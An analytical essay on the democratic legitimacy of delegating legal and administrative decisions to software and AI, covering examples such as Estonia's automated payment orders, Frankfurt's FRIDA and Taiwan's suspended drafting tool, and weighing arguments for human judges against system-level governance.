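# Democratic Legitimacy and Human Governance of AI Legal Decision-Making

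## What is delegated to machines and what democratic legitimacy demands

Adjudication means deciding how the law applies to a particular person or dispute. Judges do it in court, but most people encounter it when an agency refuses a benefit, allocates housing or rules on an immigration application. JUSTICE (2025), a British law-reform charity, counts such agency decisions as part of the justice system and observes that they affect almost everyone.

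Delegation means giving a system the task of reaching a legal decision that a judge or official would otherwise reach. Agencies have delegated routine decisions to software for years, and since about 2023 several courts have tested AI that writes parts of rulings. These experiments raise a question about democratic legitimacy, which means that public power is rightful because it rests on the people subject to it and stays answerable to them. A court order can empty a bank account, and if software produced the order, someone still has to be able to show where the power to do that came from.

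### A scale of delegation

Delegation covers very different arrangements, and the table ranks them by how much of the outcome a human still settles.

| Degree of delegation | What the software produces | What remains for a human | In use in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research help | Relevant law, sorted or summarised files | The whole decision | South Korea's court research platform |
| Recommendation | A proposed outcome or range | Choosing the outcome and giving reasons | Sentencing systems in the United States, Malaysia and China |
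| Draft ruling | Text for an outcome the judge has chosen | The outcome and the final wording | FRIDA in Frankfurt, for traffic offences |
| Machine decision approved by a human | Outcome and text | Yes or no | No clear case in the courts |
| Machine decision open to appeal | A decision that takes effect unless someone contests it | The contested cases | Estonia's payment orders, with a reservation |
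| Final machine decision | A decision nobody can contest | Nothing | None |

Research help is the least controversial use of AI in courts. The administrative arm of South Korea's Supreme Court has quietly rolled out its own platform for legal research and trial management, according to The Korea Times' *AI expected to streamline dockets, reduce backlogs in Korean courts*. German courts are developing or piloting similar aids. Codefy, piloted in Frankfurt, processes thousands of pages of a court file, sorts the documents and links the evidence. AKIRA, initially intended for the social courts, is meant to summarise files so that judges have more time for the legal assessment. Even these aids have some influence on the result, since a judge who works from a summary depends on what it includes.

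The working examples of AI recommendations come from criminal sentencing. Ho (2025), in *Judges and Algorithms*, a Taiwanese master's thesis, compares the sentencing systems that the United States, Malaysia and China have put into practice. Ho finds that they can make sentences more consistent but may also reduce judges' discretion to choose between lawful outcomes. A German project at the University of Cologne and a Fraunhofer institute would show judges how other courts punished comparable offences, but as of June 2026 nobody had tried it in practice.

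Drafting rulings has drawn the most attention, though some of the best-known examples are out of date. Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, announced in August 2023 that a language model would draft rulings in simple criminal cases. According to Taipei Times (2023), the developers had trained the model on rulings from 1996 to 2021, and the judge would enter whether the defendant was guilty, whether there was a confession and which provisions applied before asking for a draft. Liu (2026), in *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents*, reports that the Judicial Yuan has suspended the system. In China, the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court piloted a drafting system in 2023 for loan, labour and lease disputes, with a claimed accuracy of 70%, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings*. If that figure means the share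 of sound drafts, three in every ten were faulty and judges had to identify them.

Frankfurt's "Frauke" (short for the German for "Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator") analyses the filings in air-passenger claims, extracts the case data and proposes blocks of text for the judgment. A document of the Landtag NRW, the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, says the court had trialled it, but whether it is in use today is unclear. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Germany* (2026), an inventory of AI in the German justice system as of June, does not list Frauke, though it concentrates on criminal justice and might have left out a civil tool. It does list FRIDA, which the Frankfurt District Court built for traffic offences. FRIDA extracts procedural details from the electronic file using fixed search criteria and assembles documents from prepared text. Hesse's justice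 ministry reports that judges' experience with it has been good, so FRIDA is the safer example of a drafting tool in current use.

A draft ruling differs from a machine decision that a human approves in the order of events. In Taiwan's design, the judge decided guilt before the model wrote anything. If the software instead proposes the outcome and the text together, the judge only approves them. No court openly claims to work this way. Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, may come close. *When Justice Becomes Code*, a Cambridge University Press essay on trust in judicial AI, cites it as a case of automated welfare decisions "with limited human oversight", which could mean a hurried approval or none at all. Courts can also let a drafting tool decide cases without meaning to, because this happens whenever a judge signs a draft without reading it.

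Estonia is the main example of a machine decision that stands unless someone objects. It has a fast procedure for undisputed debts, handled by one department of one county court. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes the procedure as of March 2026. Creditors file claims of up to €8,000 electronically, and algorithms prepare payment orders from the information the parties supply. A creditor can enforce the order like a judgment. Humans keep particular tasks, such as checking that the court has jurisdiction and that the papers reached the debtor. The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) denied any project or ambition to build a "robot judge" and called *Wired*'s 2019 report of one misleading, but the myth has persisted.

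The accounts differ on how much those humans do. In 2022 the ministry wrote that court officials carried out the procedure, that the system generated and sent the documents without anyone needing to sign them, and that fuller automation was still a plan. The Oxford Institute's later account attributes more of the work to the software. The system may have changed in between, or the two accounts may emphasize different parts of the same process. In both accounts, issuing the orders is very different from a judge weighing evidence, and the procedure relies on the debtor to object. Villu Kõve, Chief Justice of Estonia's Supreme Court, had described much the same arrangement in 2020, when he said that AI might handle standard, non-discretionary matters from start to finish, with humans handling disputes and appeals.

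No country discussed here lets a machine decide without recourse to a human. Germany's government rules this out on constitutional grounds, and even the system Kõve outlines would still allow an appeal to a human.

### Rule-based software and language models

FRIDA and the Estonian payment orders both rely on rule-based software, an older kind than ChatGPT. A rule-based program follows instructions that people wrote in advance. For example, if a claim is for €8,000 or less and the debtor has not objected, the program produces an order for the amount claimed. Such a program is deterministic, which JUSTICE defines as always giving the same output for the same input. A lawyer can check the instructions against the statute for differences.

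A language model has no such list. Developers train it on a very large body of text until it predicts well which fragment of a word comes next. To write, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment given all the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The selection is usually partly random, so the same case file can yield two different drafts. An operator can remove almost all of the randomness, but this only makes the output repeatable. No step in the calculation checks the sentence against the law. Liu considers this way of producing text in fundamental conflict with the certainty that law requires and with the judge's duty to give reasons.

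Rule-based software and language models also fail differently. A wrong rule causes the same error in every case it applies to. The harm can be wide, but once someone understands the error, the agency can search its records for the other affected cases. A language model's errors are scattered across cases and written in fluent prose. According to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes and misstated case outcomes, and an appeal court in Georgia overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. Testing a sample of such drafts gives an error rate but does not identify which of the untested drafts contain errors.

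Some designs fall in between. Although a tool that picks from passages people wrote beforehand, as Frauke did, may pick the wrong one, it cannot invent a precedent. That is an advantage in routine cases, but it is easy to miss when all these tools are called "AI".

Most of the law on automated decisions dates from the rule-based period. Estonia's payment-order procedure, for example, took effect in 2006. Nyman-Metcalf explains in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that Estonia permits automated administrative decisions in the separate statutes for each field because its legislators chose, from the late 1990s, to treat technology as a tool and write it into general legislation rather than pass a separate act on automation. This works well enough when an agency knows what its program will do with a given set of facts, but a permission drafted on that assumption may not cover a model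 whose output the operator cannot predict. Newer laws, such as the EU's AI Act, were written with such models in mind, and the Act classifies tools that help judges apply the law as "high-risk".

### Why courts and agencies want to delegate

Air-passenger claims in Germany show the pressure most clearly. EU law entitles passengers to compensation for many delays and cancellations, and the resulting lawsuits are very similar. The local court in Cologne, which is responsible for Lufthansa, had about 37,300 proceedings, according to a count by the German judges' association cited in the Landtag NRW document. dpa-AFX (2025) put the number of passenger claims at more than 130,000 in its report on a new federal portal for filing them.

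Software generates part of this volume of passenger-rights claims. The Justizministerkonferenz's *Effizientere Bearbeitung von Fluggastrechteklagen bei Gericht durch den Einsatz von digitalen Systemen* (2021), a resolution of Germany's federal and state justice ministers, noted that passengers and airlines had begun to rely on specialised legal technology while judges were still waiting for theirs. The state now deliberately adds to the courts' caseload through a federal portal that uses standard questions to check whether a passenger may have a claim, then lets the passenger prepare the lawsuit without a lawyer. The portal gives access to justice to people who would otherwise have given up on a few hundred euros.

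Germany went further in 2026 with a trial of an online procedure for payment claims of up to €10,000, normally without an oral hearing, according to the Cologne bar association (Rechtsanwaltskammer Köln, 2026). Eight local courts were in the first group, five more joined on June 1, and others are taking part for air-passenger claims only. A human judge still decides, but claims that arrive as structured data are much easier to automate later than letters.

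Delegating a procedure can spare judges a large amount of work, as it does in Estonia. In 2020 the country's county courts received 45,566 applications for payment orders and 33,658 other civil matters, according to NJORD Law Firm, which cites the courts' yearbook. With the 152 judges the county courts had in early 2021, that is about 220 ordinary civil matters per judge. If judges had also handled the payment orders, the figure would have been about 520. Both figures leave out the criminal cases these judges also hear, so they understate the total caseload.

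Evidence that newer AI tools shorten the queues is much thinner. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, Germany's federal government told parliament in 2026 that its court AI projects aim to relieve the backlog. Lower Saxony's "Maki" is meant to help judges with mass proceedings. Asked about complaints that AI-written filings are flooding the courts, the government said it had no reliable figures. It did report that anonymisation software now finds the details to remove better than manual processing does, but anonymising a judgment is clerical work done after the decision. In South Korea, too, relief for crowded dockets is so far only expected.

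Some people never reach a court. JUSTICE lists barriers to understanding the law and getting trustworthy advice alongside the backlogs, and it warns against treating efficiency as a goal in itself. It says an AI project should improve access, the fairness of decisions or openness to scrutiny, and that its backers should be able to say which. This test is sensible because a faster procedure mostly helps whoever starts it, which in debt cases is the creditor.

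### Where legitimacy comes from

Public decisions usually draw their legitimacy from who authorised them, how they were made and how good their results are, which political scientists call input, throughput and output legitimacy. An Estonian payment order has some claim to each. Parliament passed the code of civil procedure that provides for it, the debtor receives notice and can object, and creditors recover undisputed debts without a trial.

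Strength in one source of legitimacy does not make up for the absence of another. If a ministry secretly installed a program that decided benefit claims more accurately than its staff, the results would be better, but claimants would still be subject to a power that nobody had granted. Supporters of court AI tend to argue from results such as speed and consistency, while critics tend to argue from authorisation and procedure, so the two sides can debate without addressing each other's points.

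The lack of an election cannot by itself disqualify a machine from making legal decisions, because most countries do not elect their judges or the officials who decide housing applications either. The legitimacy of these officeholders comes from law and procedure. A statute creates the office, a lawful process fills it, the holder must hear the parties and apply rules that an elected legislature can change, and a higher court can correct the result.

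An unelected judge is acceptable largely because a person holds the office and can be made to explain a ruling. Germany's justice ministry relied on this when it told parliament that the constitution reserves judicial power to judges and that a human must make the final decision and answer for it personally. Software holds no office, so any legitimacy its decisions have must come from the people who authorised it and remain in charge of it. The legal philosopher John Danaher, whose argument the Cambridge University Press essay summarises, calls government by algorithm "algocracy" and warns that democratic legitimacy may erode when public decisions pass to opaque systems. On this view, opacity breaks the link between a decision and the people in charge, because the legislature and the affected person cannot hold anyone to account for a decision if they cannot find out how it was made.

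Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide. Surveys and experiments can measure it, which makes it a convenient proxy for legitimacy itself. The essay does not clearly separate the two, and treats public trust as what AI in the courts puts at risk. Trust matters because courts depend on people obeying rulings they dislike, but it is poor evidence of legitimacy when people do not know what they are trusting. Estonia tells parties that their case is in an expedited procedure, but does not expressly tell them in the official description that the initial decision is semi-automated, as the Oxford Institute points out. Paying without complaint therefore does not mean that a debtor has accepted an automated decision.

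In September 2023, the Taiwan Bar Association, the Judicial Reform Foundation and other groups demanded that the Judicial Yuan first explain to the public how its drafting tool would assist judges and prevent errors and bias (Taipei Times, 2023). Judges who had tried the tool reportedly liked it, and the design left the verdict to them, but the launch still stalled. The protest did not necessarily cause the suspension, but a court is in a weak position when it has to defend a system in public before it has explained it.

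### Control of cases and control of systems

Humans can stay in charge of delegated decisions in two ways. Under case-level control, a human makes, approves or can change each decision. Under system-level governance, humans authorise the system, set its limits, monitor and revise it, and can withdraw it, without deciding each case.

Official policy for courts strongly favours the first. Germany's federal and state justice ministers declared in June 2025 that a human must make the final decision, and extended the principle to prosecutors. UNESCO's December 2025 guidelines for AI in courts and tribunals also make human oversight a principle, although there is no public sign that Germany has formally adopted them. Individual judges have written rules for themselves. *AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), a guide by a Louisiana appeal judge, explains how to draft with generative AI while keeping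 the judgment human. Schlegel stresses that the guide describes one judge's evolving practice and is no substitute for a court's own protocols. His reason for care is that a judge's mistake "becomes the law" and so carries more weight than a lawyer's.

Case-level control is supposed to ensure that a person examines the facts of each case and has a chance to notice anything unusual before the decision takes effect, and that someone can be named as responsible for it afterwards. How well this works depends on that person's attention, which a rule cannot guarantee. Even the American rulings that were withdrawn had judges' names on them. The German government lists automation bias, the human tendency to trust automated suggestions blindly, among the dangers.

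System-level governance can catch problems that case-by-case checks miss. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the number of applications revealed that lenders were not following the principles of responsible lending. After long deliberation, the judges concluded that the expedited procedure did not suit consumer credit, and the courts stopped processing these orders in payday-loan cases. In an ordinary case, the parties submit evidence and a judge examines it. The expedited procedure's flaw was that it skipped this step. An official approving the orders one at a time would have seen only correctly completed forms, so finding the flaw required looking across many cases.

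But by the time the judges found it, some people had already received orders. Estonia has more than 80,000 consumer-credit debtors, and the procedure protected only those who knew they had grounds to object and did so. A human deciding each case on the evidence might have helped the others. Whether system-level governance can replace case-level control depends on what it could have done for those debtors, and how soon.

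## Can governing the system replace a human decision in each case?

The Estonian judges who closed the payment-order procedure to payday loans did so without deciding the cases one by one. Supporters of system-level governance believe that this kind of authority over a procedure can make delegated decisions legitimate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The people may delegate legal decisions to bodies that they do not run from day to day.
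2. Such a delegation is legitimate if the law authorises it and sets its bounds, if someone answers for it, and if the people's representatives can revoke it.
3. Lawmakers can delegate decisions to an AI system on those terms.
4. Therefore, an AI system's decisions can be legitimate even though no human decides each case.

The conclusion is only that legitimate AI decisions are possible. Someone could accept it and still think that no system now in use makes legitimate decisions.

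### The premises

Hardly anyone disputes that the people may delegate decisions. Voters do not run courts, tax offices or central banks, and even German constitutional doctrine, which requires a chain of legitimation linking every official to the voters, leaves individual decisions to officials. But humans staff all these bodies, and a critic can reply that the delegation was acceptable for that reason.

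The best answer is that the court or agency is still the delegate, and the software is its tool. A legislature that lets creditors obtain payment orders for small undisputed debts has settled thousands of cases in advance, and nobody expects it to review each one. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, makes a similar point about machine learning. Because people design and deploy these systems, he thinks a demand for a human decision is really about when the human gets involved.

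I find the argument for governing the system instead of having a human decide each case less convincing for trained models than for written rules, because the people who deploy a model have not decided in advance how it will treat a particular applicant.

The second premise is too weak. Suppose a parliament passed a law requiring courts to decide guilt in parking cases by coin toss. The law would authorise the toss and limit it to parking cases, a minister would answer for it, and a later majority could repeal it. The verdicts would still be indefensible, because the result of a coin toss doesn't depend on where the driver parked. The decision procedure must therefore also depend on the facts and the law, and most objections to AI adjudication amount to proposals for further requirements on that procedure.

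The premise is also vague about whom the system's operators must answer to. Answering to parliament for how a procedure performs overall is different from answering to the person who lost their case. Revocation is similarly limited because it gives no remedy to people the system has already judged.

Estonia's payment orders come fairly close to meeting the terms of the third premise, since they are based on a statute, the sum is capped and judges can withdraw them. Other systems have failed on answerability. When Winter wrote *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, more than 20 American jurisdictions used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, in bail and sentencing decisions, and its formula was a trade secret. Winter argues that citizens who cannot find out how the score works lack information they need to evaluate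 their courts.

This can happen even with software that is neither commercial nor complicated. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025) describes a Polish program that randomly allocates cases to judges. In a single draw, it gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others. Because the source code was not public, it was hard to tell whether error or manipulation was possible, and a Warsaw court has referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. Lawmakers could prevent both failures by refusing secret formulas and publishing code. The third premise therefore holds as a claim about what is possible, but we can't infer from it what governments usually buy.

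### Judging as a human practice

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts AI as a tool for managing and summarising large volumes of material but thinks it should never displace the "fundamentally human role of judging", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. Many arguments for this view rely on tasks that machines do badly, such as questioning a witness or interpreting a vague phrase in a statute, so they get weaker as the machines improve.

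Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) makes an argument that does not depend on machines making mistakes. He imagines a "syntax monster" that has analysed the statistical patterns in existing texts so completely that it can predict what a human judge would write, word for word. People then give it the judge's job, and it rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings.

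Tom asks why he ought to pay. The monster can explain its ruling only by saying that certain patterns of characters appear with certain regularity in certain texts, which has no bearing on his question. A human judge would also fail to answer him if she could say only that she had missed lunch and that hungry judges tend to be harsher. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that the monster could replace an economist who writes daily market forecasts, because forecasts rest on causes and correlations anyway. But a ruling needs a rationale, meaning a reason that at least attempts to justify it, and he argues that any AI that reasons from correlations will lack one.

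The best reply comes from the American law professor Eugene Volokh, whose 2019 essay *Chief Justice Robots* proposes evaluating a judge by the opinions it writes. If a program regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing contests, and its operators could protect it against hacking, he thinks we should in principle accept it as a judge, even though no human judgment lay behind its opinions. On this view, Tom already has what he needs. The monster's opinion matches a human judge's, so it contains the contract, the breach and the rule that connects them to ten shillings. Tom can dispute each of these on appeal, however the opinion was produced.

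The two disagree about whether a legal reason must be somebody's actual reason for deciding a case. I think Volokh is right that lawyers could still use reasons in many of the same ways even if nobody had decided on the basis of them. An appeal court could still test the grounds, and later litigants could still cite them. But there would be no decision-maker who accepts those grounds and would have ruled differently without them.

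A good opinion-writing program might still be a poor judge. UChicago News' *How do AI 'judges' compare to human ones?* reports how Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, compared human judges and AI models on the same problems. In a war-crimes case, how sympathetic the defendant was influenced the human judges at the margins, while the AI disregarded it and followed the law. In a problem about which jurisdiction's law applied, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. These results are evidence that the models respond to the facts that the law makes relevant, at least in tests. But Posner suspects that the consistency is also a weakness, because law students apply rules in the same rigid way, and he questions whether people would want law students as judges.

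The objection is also much weaker against software that follows written rules. The rationale for an Estonian payment order is the legislature's view that creditors should be able to recover undisputed debts without a trial, and any clerk could explain this to a debtor. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is aimed at systems whose outputs come from correlations rather than written rules.

Law defines the office of judge, and lawmakers can change it. Critics who rest their case on what the office currently involves therefore leave open whether lawmakers should change it.

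### Reasons the public can examine

John Danaher's warning about "algocracy" applies to opaque systems no matter how accurate their decisions are. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari turn this worry into a test. Drawing on an existing theory of legitimacy, they hold that a decision by a court or agency is democratically legitimate only if it serves the ends that the democratic lawmaker set, it rests on reasons that fit those ends, and the public can find out what those reasons were.

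This test is hard to meet with machine learning. Suppose a legislature creates a benefit for people who are too ill to work, and the agency trains a model on 200 facts about each past claimant. The model refuses a new claim because of how all 200 facts combine. Even if the refusal is correct, nobody at the agency can connect that combination to the legislature's purpose, so the agency can tell the claimant only that people with similar records were usually ineligible.

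Winter replies that human reasoning is opaque too, so if opacity disqualifies machines, it should also disqualify judges. A judge's written explanation may not reveal the mental process that produced the ruling, and it may rationalise a preference she has not admitted even to herself. Laypeople often cannot follow the explanation either.

Winter adds that AI can improve what he calls transparency of options, the public's ability to see the alternatives to a policy and the trade-offs each involves. With a bail algorithm, for example, policymakers can simulate how many more people they would have to jail to prevent a given number of offences. Judges deciding by intuition never produce such a figure. Winter suspects that citizens gain more from seeing these trade-offs than from reading explanations of individual judgments.

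I think this reply is right that nobody can look inside a judge's head, but it leaves out how courts use written reasons. Those reasons commit the court whether or not they were the judge's real motive. An appeal court can overturn a ruling because its reasons are bad, and the next litigant can demand the same treatment on the same grounds. A machine could also produce a text for these purposes, though whether its stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem. Most people need a lawyer to understand a judgment, but the lawyer can then use it on their behalf, which nobody can do with a combination of 200 facts.

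Transparency about the options also doesn't give losing parties the explanation they want. System-level governance is well suited to showing voters the trade-offs of a bail policy, but a woman jailed under that policy wants to know why she is being held.

Beckman and his co-authors accept some uses of machine learning. They judge a tool by how far it replaces decisions that used to come with accessible reasons, and by whether the institutions around it still supply those reasons. A model that sorts incoming mail easily meets this standard because it displaces no reasons. A model that refuses sickness benefits would need an official who can justify the refusal independently of the score.

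### Trading places with the judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment on grounds of democratic equality, a defence meant to hold even if machines become better at judging. They argue that people who make decisions in a democracy should be subject to decisions of the same kind, so that the judge and the judged could in principle swap roles. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a defendant knows that she could one day be on trial herself, with that defendant on the jury. Software can never be a defendant, so they conclude that its verdict cannot be an act of self-government among equals.

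Chakravarti (2026), in *AI is showing up in court cases*, writes that jurors imagine themselves in the defendant's position and worry about hurting an innocent person. She distinguishes the quantity of uncertainty, which a machine can calculate, from its quality. Two jurors may both be somewhat unsure, one because a witness seemed evasive and the other because the jury has not yet discussed a piece of evidence. Only the second doubt calls for more discussion, and a percentage would not show which doubt a juror has.

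Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not claim that role-reversibility makes verdicts more accurate, so the objection that imagination is unreliable does not really undermine their argument. The objection does have some support, since Posner's judges were affected by how sympathetic a defendant was, even though an unsympathetic defendant has as much right to a fair ruling.

A better reply is that roles are often barely reversible even when a human decides. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely ever to apply for emergency housing, and a citizen who rules on deportations can never be deported from her own country. If legitimacy strictly required reversibility, her rulings would already be illegitimate. Supporters of system-level governance can add that reversibility might apply to the people who authorise a system, since legislators who approve automated parking fines can be fined themselves.

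Governing the system can replace a human decision in each case for parking and income tax. For immigration it makes matters worse, because the people the system judges cannot vote on it and the voters will never face it. I think role-reversibility, the principle that those who judge should also be subject to judgment, is a strong reason to keep humans on criminal juries, where the state condemns one of its own members, but a weak reason to keep them in most agency decisions.

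### A right to a human judge

Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, bases her objection on human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees a hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The UN Human Rights Committee treats this right as absolute, and Satterthwaite interprets it as requiring access to a human judge. The judges she consulted agreed, for different reasons, that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some thought that family cases need human understanding, others that only a human verdict respects a defendant's dignity, and others that AI cannot reason and so cannot give a reasoned decision.

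She extends the right to small claims, because a litigant may depend heavily on a sum that looks small to the court. This matters for any scheme that starts with low-value cases on the assumption that little is at stake.

Satterthwaite's position has some support in existing law. Huq cites Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. He also cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. But Satterthwaite interprets "tribunal" to mean "human tribunal" in her capacity as an independent expert, and her interpretation does not bind states. She also quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which traced legitimacy to the belief that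 "a fellow human has truly listened". This argument concerns perceived legitimacy, so it would weaken if people came to trust machines.

Huq addresses the worry behind a right to a human decision but rejects the right itself. One of his examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. A conscientious person eventually looked into the result and found the error. Huq considers four possible grounds for guaranteeing everyone a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the lack of reasoned or individual treatment, and harmful side effects on society. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's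 *A Right to a Better Decision* explains that he sees no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to fix.

In statistics, a tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Of the defendants it gives a 60% chance of missing court, about 60% should miss it. Calibration is useful, but it does not ensure that a tool can separate high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. If 20% of all defendants miss court, a tool that gives everyone a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not help a judge distinguish between them.

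Calibration does not rule out unequal treatment either. Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 60% and 20%, and is well calibrated for two groups of 1,000 people each. It gives the high score to 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. The table shows the results.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the high score | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, would have come to court | 200 | 80 |
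| People with the low score | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, would have come to court | 400 | 640 |
| Share of reliable people with the high score | 200 of 600, or 33% | 80 of 720, or 11% |

A reliable person in group A is three times as likely to get the high score, although the scores mean the same thing in both groups. Uneven errors are a real problem. Satterthwaite notes that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to misclassify Black defendants as high-risk. Huq intends his right to address discrimination, so it must require more than calibration in the narrow statistical sense.

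A harder limit is that the score must be checkable against an event, such as whether a defendant comes to court. When a judge decides whether a contract term is unfair, no later event proves her right or wrong. The closest substitute is what other judges would have decided, and a tool calibrated to that would reproduce their mistakes. Huq's proposal therefore fits predictions much better than adjudication in general. He more or less accepts this, since he confines machine decisions to high-volume matters with enough historical data. These include welfare, bail and the predictive side of sentencing, but exclude many of the matters that now go to civil or criminal trial.

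The slogans overstate the disagreement with Satterthwaite. Both sides would keep humans in most contested trials. They disagree about bail and perhaps about small claims, where there are many cases and the person still faces a court.

They also disagree about appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, which argues for the same kind of right as Huq, warns that reviewing individual complaints can add errors. For example, if wealthy parents contest their children's low grades and human reviewers give in, correct grades become wrong ones. The essay therefore argues that reviewers should also examine the tool's overall performance. I agree that this is necessary, but a tool can perform well overall and still be wrong about one person. Catherine Taylor would not have learned from such a review that the check had confused her record.

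Every rule has exceptions, and *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) asks whether a system gives enough weight to the chance that a particular person is one. The answer depends on how individualised the rule is, how uncertain its result is and how much harm a mistake would do. On this approach, an automated parking fine could pass, while a prison term based on evidence of the same quality might not. Unlike Satterthwaite's right, this one does not always require a human, but it still gives an individual a claim about her own case, which overall calibration does not.

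### The appeal to results

Some people would set aside the argument about delegation and defend AI judges on results alone. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises Zoe McCallum's case for preferring an AI judge. McCallum argues that the machine has a complete understanding of the law, does not decide differently at different times of day, and is less biased than human judges. Winter holds that AI only has to be better than human judges, and that we may be obliged to adopt it once it is.

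The best evidence Winter cites for this view is about bail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on records from a dataset of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, then tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. It predicted who would miss court or be arrested again much better than the judges did. In simulations, the city could have cut these failures by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people without more failures. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. One explanation for the judges' worse predictions is that they give too much weight to the current charge and too little to the defendant's record.

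These figures come from simulations, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But even the lower figures are large, and they concern people's liberty. Speed can also affect liberty. Satterthwaite reports that about a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial and that Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment. Brazil's VICTOR system takes seconds to do admissibility checks that take a person 44 minutes on average. Anyone who insists on a human decision in every case should have to justify the wait to the people whose cases are pending.

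Still, results alone cannot justify delegation, because somebody has to decide which results count. The New York algorithm could be used to reduce either offences or the number of people in jail, and its accuracy cannot determine which is better. The public or its representatives should make that choice. Re-arrest is also a contestable measure, since it depends partly on where the police patrol.

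A machine can also outperform a human by answering an easier question. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on quantifiable facts, and that this changes the nature of the decision. For example, where a sentencing judge might ask whether a man has changed, a program could instead estimate the probability that he will be arrested again, and do so very accurately.

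Downes has another doubt. He thinks that people sense differences between cases that they cannot name, and that today's AI is a toy compared with the brain. He may be right, but a feeling that a judge cannot put into words is hard to tell from a prejudice, and the duty to give reasons is meant to control such feelings.

In Flint, Michigan, popular control led to worse results. The city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes, but in 2018, Huq recounts, it gave in to community pressure and went back to human choices, which found defective pipes far less often. The tool's higher success rate was a very good reason for residents to change their minds, but it did not give anyone the authority to overrule them. Someone should have made the case for the tool to them.

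### What better governance can fix

Better governance could help most with secrecy and the lack of public reasons. A legislature could refuse trade-secret protection for any tool that courts use, require operators to publish error rates for each group, and allow trained models only for tasks where nobody is owed an explanation. For refusals of benefits, it could require written rules or an official who can defend the result without citing the score. The models would still be partly opaque, but that would no longer prevent claimants from getting a reason.

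Governing the system could partly satisfy the demand for a human judge by guaranteeing one to anyone who objects. Huq's remark about timing applies here, because the human would become involved only after the machine had decided. Whether this guarantee provides access in Satterthwaite's sense depends on how many people can use it. Auditors of the software could not find that out unless they also looked at who fails to respond.

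The objections from rationale and role-reversibility are different in kind, because more monitoring does not produce a decision-maker who accepts the grounds of the ruling or who could have been the defendant. Only a human who decides the case can meet these objections, and one who merely approves the machine's answer may not. Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requirements for human oversight have become central to efforts to regulate government algorithms, but Solove and Matsumi observe that people often review algorithmic output badly. Satterthwaite adds that a judge who checked everything properly would have to redo the machine's work, which would cancel the time saved.

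Lawmakers can respond to these two objections only by deciding where they apply. It is hard to see what a fellow citizen's judgment would add in the case of an undisputed debt. But I think both objections succeed for criminal convictions, and a legislature that agrees has to leave those decisions to a human judge or jury, however well it controls the software.

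## Authorising the delegation by law

A legislature that leaves criminal convictions to humans must still choose how to authorise machines to make any other decisions. A decision that binds someone requires a legal power, and in a democracy that power has to come from the voters. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has described in unusual detail how that power passes from voters to officials.

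### The chain from voters to a decision

The court's two leading rulings date from 1990, when it struck down a Hamburg law that let foreign residents vote for district assemblies, and 1995, when it rejected parts of a Schleswig-Holstein law that gave staff councils a say in running public offices. Neither ruling was about computers. In both, the court asked whether everyone who shared in an official decision derived their authority from the people as a whole.

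An official's authority comes from how they are appointed and from democratic control over the content of their decisions. Voters elect a parliament, parliament elects the head of government, the head of government picks ministers, and the ministers or their appointees hire the official. The court requires this chain of appointments to be unbroken. In making decisions, the official must follow parliament's statutes and the ministry's regulations and instructions, and the minister answers to parliament for the result. Nobody may instruct a judge, so control over the content of a judge's decisions consists almost entirely of the judge's duty to apply the law.

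The second route can survive when a program refuses a claim for housing benefit. If the program follows written rules that match the statute, the route may even be stronger than before, because the program cannot disregard an instruction that an official might find harsh. But the chain of appointments stops at the official who put the program into use. Nobody can appoint software, because an appointment creates duties and software cannot owe any.

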